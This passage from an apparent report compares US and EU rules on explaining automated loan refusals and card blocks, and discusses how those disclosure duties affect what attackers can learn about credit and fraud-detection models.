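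The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stressing that lenders with complex models must still give specific and accurate reasons. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on a wide range of subjects. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that guidance. A lender can't avoid the duty by choosing a model its own staff don't understand.

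In their 2011 guidance on model risk, bank supervisors told banks to have models tested by people who hadn't built them. This included models bought from outside companies, even if the seller kept some details secret. In that case a bank could test how the results changed with the inputs, much as an attacker without the weights would. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance with a version that lets banks adjust their testing to the model's importance. They didn't ask banks to publish anything in either version, so a bank can show a model to examiners and still keep it secret from applicants.

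### Why a fraud team can keep more secret

The rules on loans require lenders to disclose some things about a decision but leave others confidential:

| Information | Refused applicant in the EU | Refused applicant in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons or factors | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure and principles behind an automated decision | Yes, on request | No general duty |
| Weights | Not normally, but an authority or court can examine them and decide | No |
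| Source code | Not normally | No |

A card fraud team has fewer obligations to explain its decisions. Regulation B generally doesn't require a statement of reasons for refusing a card payment at the till. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires a bank to explain why it has blocked a card, unless the explanation would compromise security. The GDPR still covers fraud detection, but one blocked payment is less likely than a refused loan to affect someone seriously enough to trigger the rights on automated decisions. Closing their account might well do so.

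This difference affects what an attacker can learn. A lender has to name the factors behind a refusal, and in Germany applicants may be able to calculate one of the model's main inputs themselves, while a thief whose payment fails may see only "declined". The bank can hide the reason, the aggregated features and the card's history. In *FRAUD-RLA*, much of the random forest's protection came from hidden card histories.

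Lenders have other protections that a fraud team lacks. They usually know who is applying and have time to ask for a payslip or call an employer before lending, whereas a card network has to decide within moments and may never learn who used the card. A lender can therefore put more effort into checking the fields that its refusal notices reveal, such as length of employment.
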